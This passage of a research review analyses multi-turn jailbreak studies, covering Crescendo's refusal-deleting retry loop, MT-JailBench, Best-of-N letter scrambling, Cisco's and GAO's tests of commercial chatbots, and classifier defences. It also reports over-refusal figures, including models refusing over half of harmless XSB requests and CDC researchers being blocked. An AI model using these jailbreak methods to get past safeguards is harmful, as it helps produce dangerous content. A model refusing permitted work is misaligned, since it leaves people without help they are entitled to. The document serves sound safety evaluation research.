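In *ShallowDefend*, which shares several authors with MultiBreak, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test. They trained models on conversations from five multi-turn attack methods, mixed with an equal number of harmless chats. In their own method, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then the word "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when that decision is right for the conversation's final turn. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on safe replies to the same kind of conversations. GPT-5 mini judged the replies, and XSTest and XSB measure over-refusal.

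| Model | MultiBreak: harmful replies | CoSafe | MHJ | XSTest: harmless requests refused | XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 15.1% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| with fine-tuning | 13.0% | 11.5% | 44.9% | 14.0% | 45.6% |
| with trained decisions | 3.4% | 1.6% | 41.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 17.4% | 77.7% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| with fine-tuning | 50.4% | 11.5% | 64.4% | 17.6% | 40.9% |
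| with trained decisions | 2.4% | 0.7% | 24.8% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

None of the MultiBreak conversations were in the training data, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the models that gave almost no harmful replies to MultiBreak still replied harmfully to 25% to 42% of the conversations written by people. A developer who tested only on the machine-written collections would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

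Over-refusal is also a bigger problem for ordinary users than Ma and colleagues suggest when they call it modest. Both trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, and Qwen3-8B had refused fewer than one in six before training. Adding more harmless chats to the training data reduced over-refusal only slightly.

Ma and colleagues replayed fixed scripts for all the multi-turn attacks in their evaluation. They name the lack of attackers who adapt to the model's replies as an open limitation.

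## Do extra turns matter, or only extra attempts: MT-JailBench

Unlike the fixed scripts in MultiBreak, an adaptive attack adjusts to each of the model's replies. Developers of adaptive attacks usually attribute their success to the conversation, which they say leads the model turn by turn to answer a request it would have refused outright. But an adaptive attack also gets more tries than a single message, uses each refusal to improve the next try, and often has its own judge. Any of these could raise the success rate even if the earlier turns had no effect on the model.

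### Crescendo and its retries

The best-known adaptive attack is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attack opens with a harmless question about the topic and asks for a little more each time, referring back to the model's own replies. In the automated version, GPT-4 writes each message based on the target's last reply. If the target refuses, the program deletes the exchange from the target's history, so the refusal can't affect later replies, and rewords the message, up to ten times. Each conversation has up to ten rounds, and the team ran ten conversations per request.

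One comparison tested Crescendo against other attacks on 50 requests. Two of those attacks, many-shot and PAIR, use single messages. Many-shot fills one long message with examples of compliance, and PAIR rewrites the request.

| Attack | GPT-4: average run | GPT-4: at least one of ten runs | Gemini Pro: average run | Gemini Pro: at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
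| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |

Crescendo leads in every column, but one run can use ten or more messages. On both models, ten many-shot messages succeeded on more requests than an average Crescendo run, with about as many replies from the target. This comparison is rough because many-shot messages are much longer.

A smaller test in the same paper uses a mild request and no retries. The team asked Llama 2 70B for a history of English profanity, then for a history of one swear word, and finally for a paragraph using "it". They measured how likely the model was to begin its final reply with "Sure" instead of the "I" of "I cannot". The probability was 99.9% after both earlier messages and 17.3% without the first one. When the last message named the word instead of saying "it", the probability fell below 1%, even after both earlier messages.

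This is direct evidence that context can matter, but it covers only one mild request, and a reply that begins with "Sure" may still fail to provide what was asked for. The context also worked only when combined with a vague final message.

### Five attacks under the same limits

For MT-JailBench, released in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks in a common framework and ran them on 159 requests from HarmBench. The attacks are Crescendo, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door, ActorBreaker (called ActorAttack in some other papers) and X-Teaming. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message during the conversation. The other three plan their messages in advance and revise them when something goes wrong.

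Each attack ran under two budgets, both limited to five turns. The large budget allowed up to 50 messages to the target and roughly followed each attack's original design. For example, ActorBreaker could try five separate plans and X-Teaming could try ten. The small budget allowed ten messages, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

The team also used three judges, adapted from the attacks' own papers. Two answer yes or no, and the third scores replies from 1 to 5. The table averages the published success rates over four targets: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B.

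| Attack | Own judge, large budget | Own judge, small budget | All three judges agree, large budget | All three judges agree, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 88.7% | 68.4% | 38.9% | 32.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| X-Teaming | 77.8% | 54.5% | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Crescendo | 57.9% | 58.8% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 16.7% |

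Crescendo ranks fourth of five in the first column, which is closest to how papers normally report results, but first in the last column. Its lead over X-Teaming there could be chance, since the two differ by only four to eight points on any one model and X-Teaming does better on GPT-5. Both are well ahead of the other three.

With the smaller budget, ActorBreaker lost more than half of its successes and X-Teaming nearly a third. Crescendo's results hardly changed, but its larger budget had allowed only more rewordings of refused messages and no fresh conversations. Russinovich and colleagues' own results show how much Crescendo gains from fresh conversations. On GPT-4o, Crescendo did five points better with the smaller budget, which is probably chance and suggests how much these figures vary between runs.

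The choice of judge mattered even more for some attacks. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell by about 66 points when all three judges had to agree. Even among the two yes-or-no judges, one reported less than half the success rate of the other. An attack stops when its own judge reports a success, so a lenient judge can end the conversation on a weak answer that further turns might have improved. This may explain part of the drop.

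The unanimous verdict can also be wrong. All three judges are GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may make the same mistakes, and a real success isn't counted if any one of them misses it.

### What each part of an attack contributes

Zhang and colleagues divide an attack into five parts: a strategy, a way of writing messages, a way of revising them, rules for when to retry or restart, and a judge. To see which parts matter, they started with Crescendo and swapped in the other attacks' parts for writing, revising and retrying, with GPT-4o as the target.

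How an attack wrote its messages made the largest difference. Replacing Crescendo's method with any of the others lowered the success rate substantially, while changing the revision and retry rules had moderate effects. The two attacks that write their messages during the conversation did best, which may mean that reading the replies helps. But MT-JailBench had to simplify some parts to make them interchangeable. It also allowed each of the other attacks only one plan, which put an attack designed to choose among several at a disadvantage.

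MT-JailBench also tests whether an attacker needs many different strategies. One version of the attack used Crescendo's single strategy up to 15 times and relied on randomness in the attacking model to vary the messages. The other used a new X-Teaming strategy for each run. The Crescendo version succeeded on many requests in its first few runs, while the X-Teaming version improved more gradually, but both ended with about the same success rate.

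The separate strategies added little variety. Opening messages from different runs against GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.77 with separate strategies and 0.81 with a single one, where 1 means identical in meaning. Averaged over all turns, the figures were 0.81 and 0.82. Much of what looks like strategic variety in these attacks may therefore just be more attempts.

To check the measurements, the team combined the parts that had tested best into a new attack. It beat both attacks it drew on against 19 of 21 models, so the results for individual parts had some predictive value. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where Crescendo did better. In the same test, Crescendo succeeded on 30.8% of requests to Sonnet 4.5 and X-Teaming on only 3.1%, so a tester who used only X-Teaming would have underestimated the model's vulnerability about tenfold.

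MT-JailBench shows that changes in budget and judge can reverse a ranking of multi-turn attacks. It has no single-message attack for comparison, so it can't measure how much the turns themselves contribute.

### How far attempts alone can go

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested a single-turn attack that uses no feedback. It randomly alters the letters of a request, for example by scrambling or capitalizing them, and sends each version in a new conversation until one gets a harmful reply or the attack reaches its limit on attempts. They used 159 HarmBench requests, the same number as Zhang and colleagues, and people checked every reply that the automatic judge flagged.

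Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the plain requests on the first try. With random changes, the success rate was 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% and 89%. The growth roughly follows

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b},$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model. As $N$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. Sonnet's two published rates imply $b \approx 0.28$, so ten times as many attempts cut $-\log(\text{ASR})$ roughly in half. That would put Sonnet at about 62% after 1,000 attempts. From the first 1,000 attempts, the team predicted the success rate at 10,000 to within 4.4 percentage points on average, though they tended to guess too low for the models that ended with high rates.

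The random changes helped more than extra attempts alone. Over 500 attempts on three models, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repeats of the original. But few of the successful versions were reliable. When resent at the same temperature, they worked 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model, so the attack mostly finds lucky combinations of wording and sampling.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that growth follows a fixed power law. In this model each request has a difficulty $E$, normally distributed across requests, and the share still unbroken after $N$ attempts is approximately

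$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(-N e^{-E}\right)\right].$$

A normal distribution has few extremely hard requests, so the unbroken share eventually falls faster than any fixed power of $N$. That would fit the low forecasts by Hughes and colleagues. Biroli's evidence comes from open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly with random noise added to their internal representation of the text, so it may not apply to commercial models. A developer who extrapolates from a small test should at least consider that the fixed power law may be too optimistic.

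Repeated attempts can also explain some results that look like effects of conversation. Li and colleagues' red teamers broke the circuit-breaker defence on 51.7% of requests. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against a circuit-breaker model, compared with an average of 3.8% for a variety of single-turn attacks. The paper takes the gap as a sign that the defence doesn't generalise well to multi-turn attacks. Yet Hughes and colleagues reached 52% on a circuit-breaker model with scrambled single messages. The three tests used different requests and judges, but the defence apparently fails against single messages too, given enough attempts.

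*AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the improvement to the adaptive conversation. If each of the five turns were an independent attempt with a 35% chance, the expected rate would be $1 - 0.65^5 \approx 88\%$. Requests differ in difficulty, so five real attempts would probably succeed somewhat less often than that. The conversation may account for any difference between that lower rate and the reported 86%, but this can't be determined from the two published rates.

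It is also possible to overestimate how much feedback helps. *LIAR* (2024) examined PAIR on GPT-3.5 and attributed most of its success to sampling many opening prompts, and less to the later rewriting.

### The case for turns

The strongest argument for adaptive conversation is its efficiency. With at most ten messages, Crescendo got GPT-4o to comply with 67.3% of requests, counting only successes on which Zhang and colleagues' judges all agreed. By the growth law, random scrambling would need roughly 400 attempts to reach the same rate. That difference matters to an attacker who risks a ban with every suspicious message. But Crescendo also uses a capable model to write its messages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the conversation.

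*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It uses the same requests, targets and judge for single-message and multi-turn attacks, though the number of calls to the target differed between attacks. The table averages the results over three sets of requests.

| Attack | Format | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single message | 71.2% | 47.5% | 3.9% |
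| PAIR | Single message | 29.8% | 26.4% | 4.2% |
| Crescendo | Multi-turn | 55.8% | 21.7% | 8.5% |
| ActorBreaker | Multi-turn | 37.3% | 37.0% | 35.4% |
| X-Teaming | Multi-turn | 44.5% | 35.6% | 35.1% |

On the first two models, the best single-message attack beats all the multi-turn ones. On GPT-OSS-20B, the single-message attacks nearly always fail, while ActorBreaker and X-Teaming succeed about a third of the time. So whether extra turns help may depend on the target model. A model that has learned to catch harmful single messages may still miss a harmful goal spread over several messages. But Crescendo also uses several turns and does poorly on GPT-OSS-20B, so extra turns aren't enough by themselves.

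Training an attacker to use more turns doesn't always help either. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train the same small model to attack in one turn or in two.

| Target | One-turn attacker | Two-turn attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.3% | 33.2% |
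| Qwen3-14B | 96.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.1% | 28.3% |

This probably reflects the attacker's training more than the targets' weaknesses. A two-turn attacker could in principle save the best single message for its second turn, so a much lower score suggests that it learned badly. Huang and colleagues suspect that more turns make it harder to work out which message earned the reward, and that the untrained attacker tends towards direct requests. On a different task, getting a model to forget a preference the user had stated earlier, the two-turn attacker did better against all five targets.

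### Which turns contribute

Credit assignment means working out which message led to the reward. Reinforcement learning usually gives every message in a successful attack the same credit. He et al. questioned this by removing one earlier message and its reply from a conversation, then having the target answer the same final message again.

In successful attacks, removing a turn made the new reply safe 47.1% of the time. MT-JailBench calls these turns critical and the other 52.9% redundant. In failed attacks, removing a turn led to a harmful reply only 5.9% of the time.

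The first figure is weaker evidence for context than it looks, because the target wrote a new reply each time, and replies vary. If a final message works only 70% of the time with its full history, then 30% of turns will look critical even when removing them has no effect. Resending the final message with its full history would show how much of the 47.1% is due to chance. The figure could also be too low, because when two turns do the same job, each will look redundant if the other is still there.

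Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, cut messages only from the beginning. They sent the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation and let the target write new replies. If the full attack reached a score of $v$ and its last $k$ messages reach $\tilde{v}_k$, then the "effective horizon" is

$$H = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_k \ge v - \epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. For 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, $H$ averaged 51% of the original length, or between two and three messages. In two-turn attacks, the last message was enough by itself 54% of the time for X-Teaming and 64% for TROJail, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

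This result offers some support for both sides. Half the messages were unnecessary once the attack had been found, but if context had no effect, one message out of five should have been enough. The method also makes horizons look shorter, because each length tested gives the attack another chance to succeed by luck, and the shortest success counts. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would be more robust. They also stress that an early message can be unnecessary in a replay but still have helped the attacker find the later ones.

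Their training experiment supports that distinction. Giving reduced credit to messages before the horizon raised the rate of success within three attempts by an average of 6.9 percentage points across nine combinations of target and test set. Giving them no credit made results worse in four of the nine. The early messages seem to help, either by changing what the target will say or by helping the attacker learn what to ask.

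Earlier context can also make an attack less likely to succeed. Wei and colleagues gave failed X-Teaming attacks five more turns, starting from the point where each had come closest to success. The success rate across six models rose by an average of 10.5 points when the attacks kept the full history up to that point, and by 17.4 points when they kept only the part needed to reproduce it. The earlier turns may have made the target more likely to refuse, but finding the shorter history took extra replays, so the two versions didn't have equal budgets.

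He and colleagues also found that attacks on Qwen2.5 7B often recovered after an early refusal, while those on GPT-OSS-20B rarely did. An early refusal may make GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse again, or the requests it refuses early may be the hardest to get answered.

### An experiment that would separate them

To separate the effect of context from that of retries, a tester could run four conditions with the same attacking model, requests, target, judge and total number of messages.

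| Condition | Target sees earlier turns | Attacker reads earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| Varied single messages | No | No |
| Adaptive single messages, each in a new conversation | No | Yes |
| Prewritten conversation | Yes | No |
| Adaptive conversation | Yes | Yes |

The difference between the first two conditions would measure how much feedback helps an attacker, and the difference between the second and the fourth would measure how much context helps an attacker that already has feedback. The messages would still differ, since an attacker writes differently when it can build on earlier turns. Folding a conversation into one message keeps the user's text the same but removes the target's intermediate replies.

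A second step would therefore hold the final message fixed. The tester would take the last message of each adaptive conversation, successful or not, and send it 20 times with its real history, 20 times with no history and 20 times after a harmless conversation of the same length. If the success rates were equal, the history would have mattered only for finding the message. Chain of Attack already does part of this while it runs. It compares replies to the same message with and without the history to choose its next step, but it measures how close each reply is to the topic, not whether it is harmful.

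The fixed-message test would need only 9,540 replies from the target for all 159 requests, fewer than the maximum Hughes and colleagues allowed for a single request.

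## Commercial models and chatbots tested in 2026

Much of the evidence comes from small open models and older commercial ones, which researchers can test cheaply and as often as they like. In 2026, two organisations tested commercial systems then in wide use. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, sent thousands of attacks to models from five companies. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four finished chatbots with their filters and account controls in place.

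### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models whose weights are not public, counting xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts and, on average, about 466 multi-turn attacks (6,986 in total), in which the attacker could adapt its messages. The table shows the nine models whose single-turn and multi-turn rates are both available or can be calculated from the published differences.

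| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
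| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The other six models, four from Anthropic and two small versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12% and 17%.

The models rank differently on the single-turn and multi-turn tests. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were almost equally resistant to single-turn attacks, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5. Nova 2 Lite answered about a third of the single-turn prompts but had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all the models.

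The difference between the two Grok settings is the easiest result to interpret because Conley and Chang used the same tests for both. Turning reasoning on lowered the multi-turn rate by about half (44.83 points) and the single-turn rate by about 30% (10.17 points). Customers choose this setting, often based on speed or price, and may not know that it affects refusals. Reasoning may not have the same effect on other models. On the DAN-style prompts in *Olmo 3*, Qwen 3 32B refused less often with reasoning on.

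Conley and Chang sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategies. Averaged over the models, success rates ran from 20.04% for Crescendo-style escalation to 29.89% for role play. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 points, which Conley and Chang give as a reason for developers to publish a separate figure for every strategy. Separate figures might still be useful, but these gaps are weak evidence for that, because the models' overall rates already differ by as much as 80.41 points. Gaps of this size would appear even if each model did equally badly under all five strategies, and Grok without reasoning did badly under all five.

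### How Cisco counted multi-turn attacks

The multi-turn rate is a share of attacks, and each conversation contains about 4.8 of them. It isn't clear from the description how several attacks fit into one conversation. Each of the five strategies may count as one attack on the same request, which would fit the five attacks per model in most topic categories, or each exchange of messages may count as an attack.

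The choice makes a large difference to what the percentages mean. On Claude Opus 4.5, 11.16% of attacks succeeded. If all the successes fell in the same few conversations, only about 11% of conversations produced a harmful reply. If the attacks in a conversation were independent, the share would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.1116)^{4.8} \approx 0.43,$$

and if no conversation contained more than one success, it would be about 54%. The published rate is compatible with all three.

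The results are also less certain because the attacks are grouped into conversations. About 466 attacks per model would give Claude Opus 4.5 a margin of error of roughly three percentage points if they were independent. But they come from only about 97 conversations per model, and if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the margin could be as wide as six points. Eight of the models scored between 7.89% and 16.20%, so their order could easily change in a second run. The gaps between those eight and Gemini 3 Pro or Grok without reasoning are far too large to be due to chance.

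Some of the rise from single-turn to multi-turn rates could also come from extra attempts. At the single-turn rates, at least one of five independent tries would succeed about 10% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 13% on GPT-5.4 and 63% on Gemini 3 Pro. This accounts for nearly all of the Claude result and about half of the GPT-5.4 result, although five real tries would succeed somewhat less often.

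### Different prompts in each test

The two rates also come from different collections of prompts. The single-turn prompts succeeded most often with hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The multi-turn categories with the highest rates include murder and human exploitation, but also branded content and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, which are different kinds of harm. A 55-point change between the tests therefore reflects both the effect of conversation and the difference in requests.

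Amazon's Nova models scored 26 to 35 points lower in multi-turn conversations than in single-turn tests. Yet a multi-turn attacker can always send the best single message first, so a well-chosen conversation should work at least as well as one message. Perhaps the single-turn collection happened to contain disguises that work well on Nova models, or the multi-turn attacker failed to use those disguises. Under either explanation, the lower scores would not mean that longer conversations make the models safer.

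The single-turn rate isn't a baseline either, because many of the prompts contain a disguise or some other manipulation, and Cisco's researchers deliberately included prompts with high success rates. They chose especially difficult prompts for violence and self-harm. As with MultiBreak, the percentages partly measure how well the researchers selected the attacks. Conley and Chang warn readers not to treat the figures as estimates of how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

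Conley and Chang also used the success labels in Cisco's data without rechecking them. They don't say how much of the labelling was automatic or how closely it agreed with human judgement. This omission is serious because earlier tests with Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini sometimes differed by more than 50 points on the same model.

The results by topic rest on even less data. In the murder category, 46 of 75 multi-turn attacks succeeded (61.33%), compared with 2 of 54 for bomb threats (3.70%), and these attacks were spread over 15 models. Conley and Chang recommend using such figures only to decide what to test next.

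They recommend that buyers have someone review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models meet that condition, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate. A model that failed 60% of both tests would not trigger a review. The rates themselves seem a better guide to danger than the gap between them.

Cisco tested the models without the system prompts, filters and other controls that a product may add. It has a commercial interest in that distinction. In its summary, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model, and then names its product, Cisco AI Defense. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the falls for Amazon's models don't fit a simple sales pitch. But Cisco tested no external filters, its own or anyone else's, so the results can't show that buying one would fix the problem.

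The summary also goes further than the data when it says that models with wide gaps tended to come from companies that emphasise capability in public, and models with narrow gaps from those that emphasise safety. With only five companies and no stated method for scoring their public messages, the evidence for this pattern is weak.

### Cisco's test on biological questions

The Wall Street Journal covered Cisco's work in a July 2026 story about biological weapons. According to The Next Web's report on that story, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Cisco's researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. Chang told the Journal that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough.

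The headline also says success rates reached 88%, a figure that probably covers all topics rather than biology alone. The article gives a range of 8% to 88% across 15 models from the same five companies, which matches the May range of 7.89% to 88.30% for all topics together. The highest figure in May was for Grok without reasoning, which isn't one of the three chatbots named in the story.

The article doesn't report the number of questions or attempts, who judged the answers, or whether the answers went beyond what a textbook contains. It shows only that Cisco got past the refusals of three leading systems at least once. That is worth knowing given the subject, but it doesn't establish whether the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon. StrongREJECT raised the same question about the Scots Gaelic replies.

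### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes spring 2026 tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used chatbots at the time. The report is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November. GAO chose two attack scenarios, one meant to cause mass casualties and the other economic damage, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. It examined the chatbots' answers and also checked whether they would work. The results are labelled A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which answer.

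All four chatbots gave information that GAO judged feasible to use in an attack, each in under 12 hours. Each chatbot's safeguards first responded to the prompts by refusing requests, removing text or suspending the account. The investigators bypassed these safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques, which it did not publish.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the full report, describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started with free accounts and later paid for three of the four services to get higher usage limits. They drew their prewritten opening prompts from academic studies and from two technical organisations, NIST and MITRE. These prompts failed on all four chatbots. The investigators then wrote follow-up messages in response to each chatbot's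 answers, which worked.

These tests show the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks in real products. A tester who had stopped after the prewritten prompts would have reported a success rate of zero, which fits the weak results for fixed templates on Anthropic's recent models. But the investigators spent more time on the adaptive attacks, which they tried after seeing the prewritten prompts fail, so the tests don't measure how much adapting helped.

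GAO planned to stop each test once the chatbot had given potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. Investigators then checked the information by consulting experts, visiting places and looking into whether they could obtain what the plans called for. They built nothing and, for safety and time reasons, did not verify every step. GAO considered a plan viable if someone "would likely be able to carry out plans made with the information provided". This test is stricter than asking a model to grade a reply, and few studies of refusals have tried anything similar.

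The plans still contained errors about the physical surroundings, including roads in the wrong places, according to the Associated Press story *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). A person might or might not notice and correct such errors, and a plan that looks workable can still fail for many other reasons.

### What four successes can show

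GAO tested each chatbot once and reports no success rate. Its report says the sample is not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of press coverage. A single successful attempt is still enough to disprove a claim that a product's safeguards will stop a persistent user.

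Some rough arithmetic shows how much further the results go. Suppose GAO's investigators had the same probability $p$ of success on each chatbot, and the tests were independent. Four successes in four tests would then happen with probability $p^4$, which falls below 5% when

$$p < 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.47.$$

On these assumptions, investigators like these would probably succeed in at least about half of their attempts at similar plans across the four products as a group. For any one chatbot, a single success rules out only success probabilities below 5%, so the tests provide very little evidence about how the products compare.

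The four tests are even weaker evidence about the general public. The investigators pretended to know little about AI, but they had studied known attack methods and had paid time to keep trying. Most people with bad intentions have neither advantage, though the techniques were common ones. The tests also can't show how much a chatbot adds to what a person could find without one. GAO says that the information wasn't new, and that the chatbots put it together in hours rather than weeks or months. That time saving is plausible, but measuring it would require a comparison group doing the same task without a chatbot.

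According to Brinsa, OpenAI responded that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT replies from the tests and found that three fell short of its current policy. That is a failure rate of less than 1% when counted by reply, but 100% when counted by test, since ChatGPT failed the one test it was given. A safety report could accurately give either figure.

There are at least three ways to reconcile them. The three bad replies may have supplied everything that mattered. The investigators may instead have built the plan mostly by combining replies that were acceptable individually, such as general facts and directions. Or OpenAI may have used a narrower standard than GAO. Better refusals would address the first case, but the second requires a safeguard that considers the aim of the whole conversation, which will sometimes mean refusing a question that would be harmless from another user.

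The companies did not dispute that such attacks are possible. In the letters that Mascaro quotes, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting a request's purpose, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google said the tests had used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that all four told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO hasn't published repeat tests that would confirm this.

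Google's point is fair, since a test from spring provides little information about a model released in autumn. But it applies to nearly every test of a commercial model, because the companies replace models faster than outside investigators can publish. GAO published its report about half a year after testing. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the work, plans hearings on AI risks for early 2027, when the evidence will be even older. A short repeat of the test with the same scenarios would be more useful to those hearings than more assurances.

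### Suspending accounts

Suspending an account is meant to stop the person, whereas a refusal protects against only one message. Suspension matters most against attacks that depend on many attempts. Someone who scrambles a request thousands of times, as in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, will send thousands of suspicious messages. If the service closes the account after the first 50, the attack's success rate at 10,000 attempts matters only if the attacker can keep opening new accounts.

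In GAO's tests, these measures came after the investigators already had the information they wanted. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat history the day after, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. A late suspension could still prevent a second attempt or alert the company to a real plot.

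In an earlier review of generative AI, GAO reported that developers said they monitor for improper use after release, and one said that it restricts users who break its policies. The Next Web reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025, and that OpenAI banned accounts after ChatGPT had answered. Experts who read some of the conversations found the information dangerously accurate, according to the same report.

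Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and planned new limits on what ChatGPT says about violence and weapons. The number of referrals is hard to interpret because it could rise with more dangerous users, better detection or a lower threshold for referral, and it doesn't show how many cases went unnoticed.

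### The effort needed to break safeguards

If a skilled attacker almost always gets through eventually, the time the attack takes is a better measure of a safeguard than the success rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, looks for universal jailbreaks, which are attack methods that work across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

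This comparison is some of the best evidence that safeguards have improved, because it holds the kind of attacker and the subject roughly constant, but it covers only two models in one field. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and protection was weaker for many other kinds of request. A company that concentrates its safeguards on biology, where it fears the worst outcomes, could make large gains there without improving its protection against fraud.

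An outsider might need more or less than seven hours. CyberScoop reports that for work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave the institute prototype safeguards, versions of its models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitors. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its classifiers. Such help should let testers find weaknesses sooner than attackers who see only the finished product. But once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, others can just copy it, at least until the company fixes it.

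GAO's tests took under 12 hours per chatbot, but that time can't be compared with the institute's seven hours, because GAO wanted one plan in one scenario and the institute wanted a method that works on many requests. GAO's investigators also tested finished products without the companies' help, and they may have had much less experience in breaking them.

### What classifiers block and whom they hinder

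Classifiers probably explain a good part of the extra effort. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. Anthropic lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then uses language models to generate many example conversations from the list. It trains one classifier on these conversations to check the user's message and another to check the reply as the model produces it, so the second can stop a reply partway through.

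In a test with 10,000 machine-written attack prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

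The reduction is probably too large to be explained by judging errors. But the machine-written prompts were a fixed set, and the public test shows that a few people who can adapt their attacks will still succeed. The later Anthropic study by Zhu and colleagues also found that defenses held up less well against the strongest attack than against most others.

An average over ordinary traffic also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. If a classifier wrongly blocks one message in 2,000, most people will never notice, because they ask about things like recipes and spreadsheets. The mistakes mainly affect people who ask about pathogens or toxins for their work, for whom the rate can be many times higher. Claude Fable 5 refused about 17% of the medical exam questions in the biomedical test described earlier, even though none came from someone planning an attack.

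According to The Next Web, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information on a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The article doesn't specify how long this lasted or how it affected their work, but an outbreak is a bad time for such interruptions. A company could give verified institutions looser settings. That would help the researchers but make their accounts more valuable to steal, and smaller laboratories might struggle to qualify.

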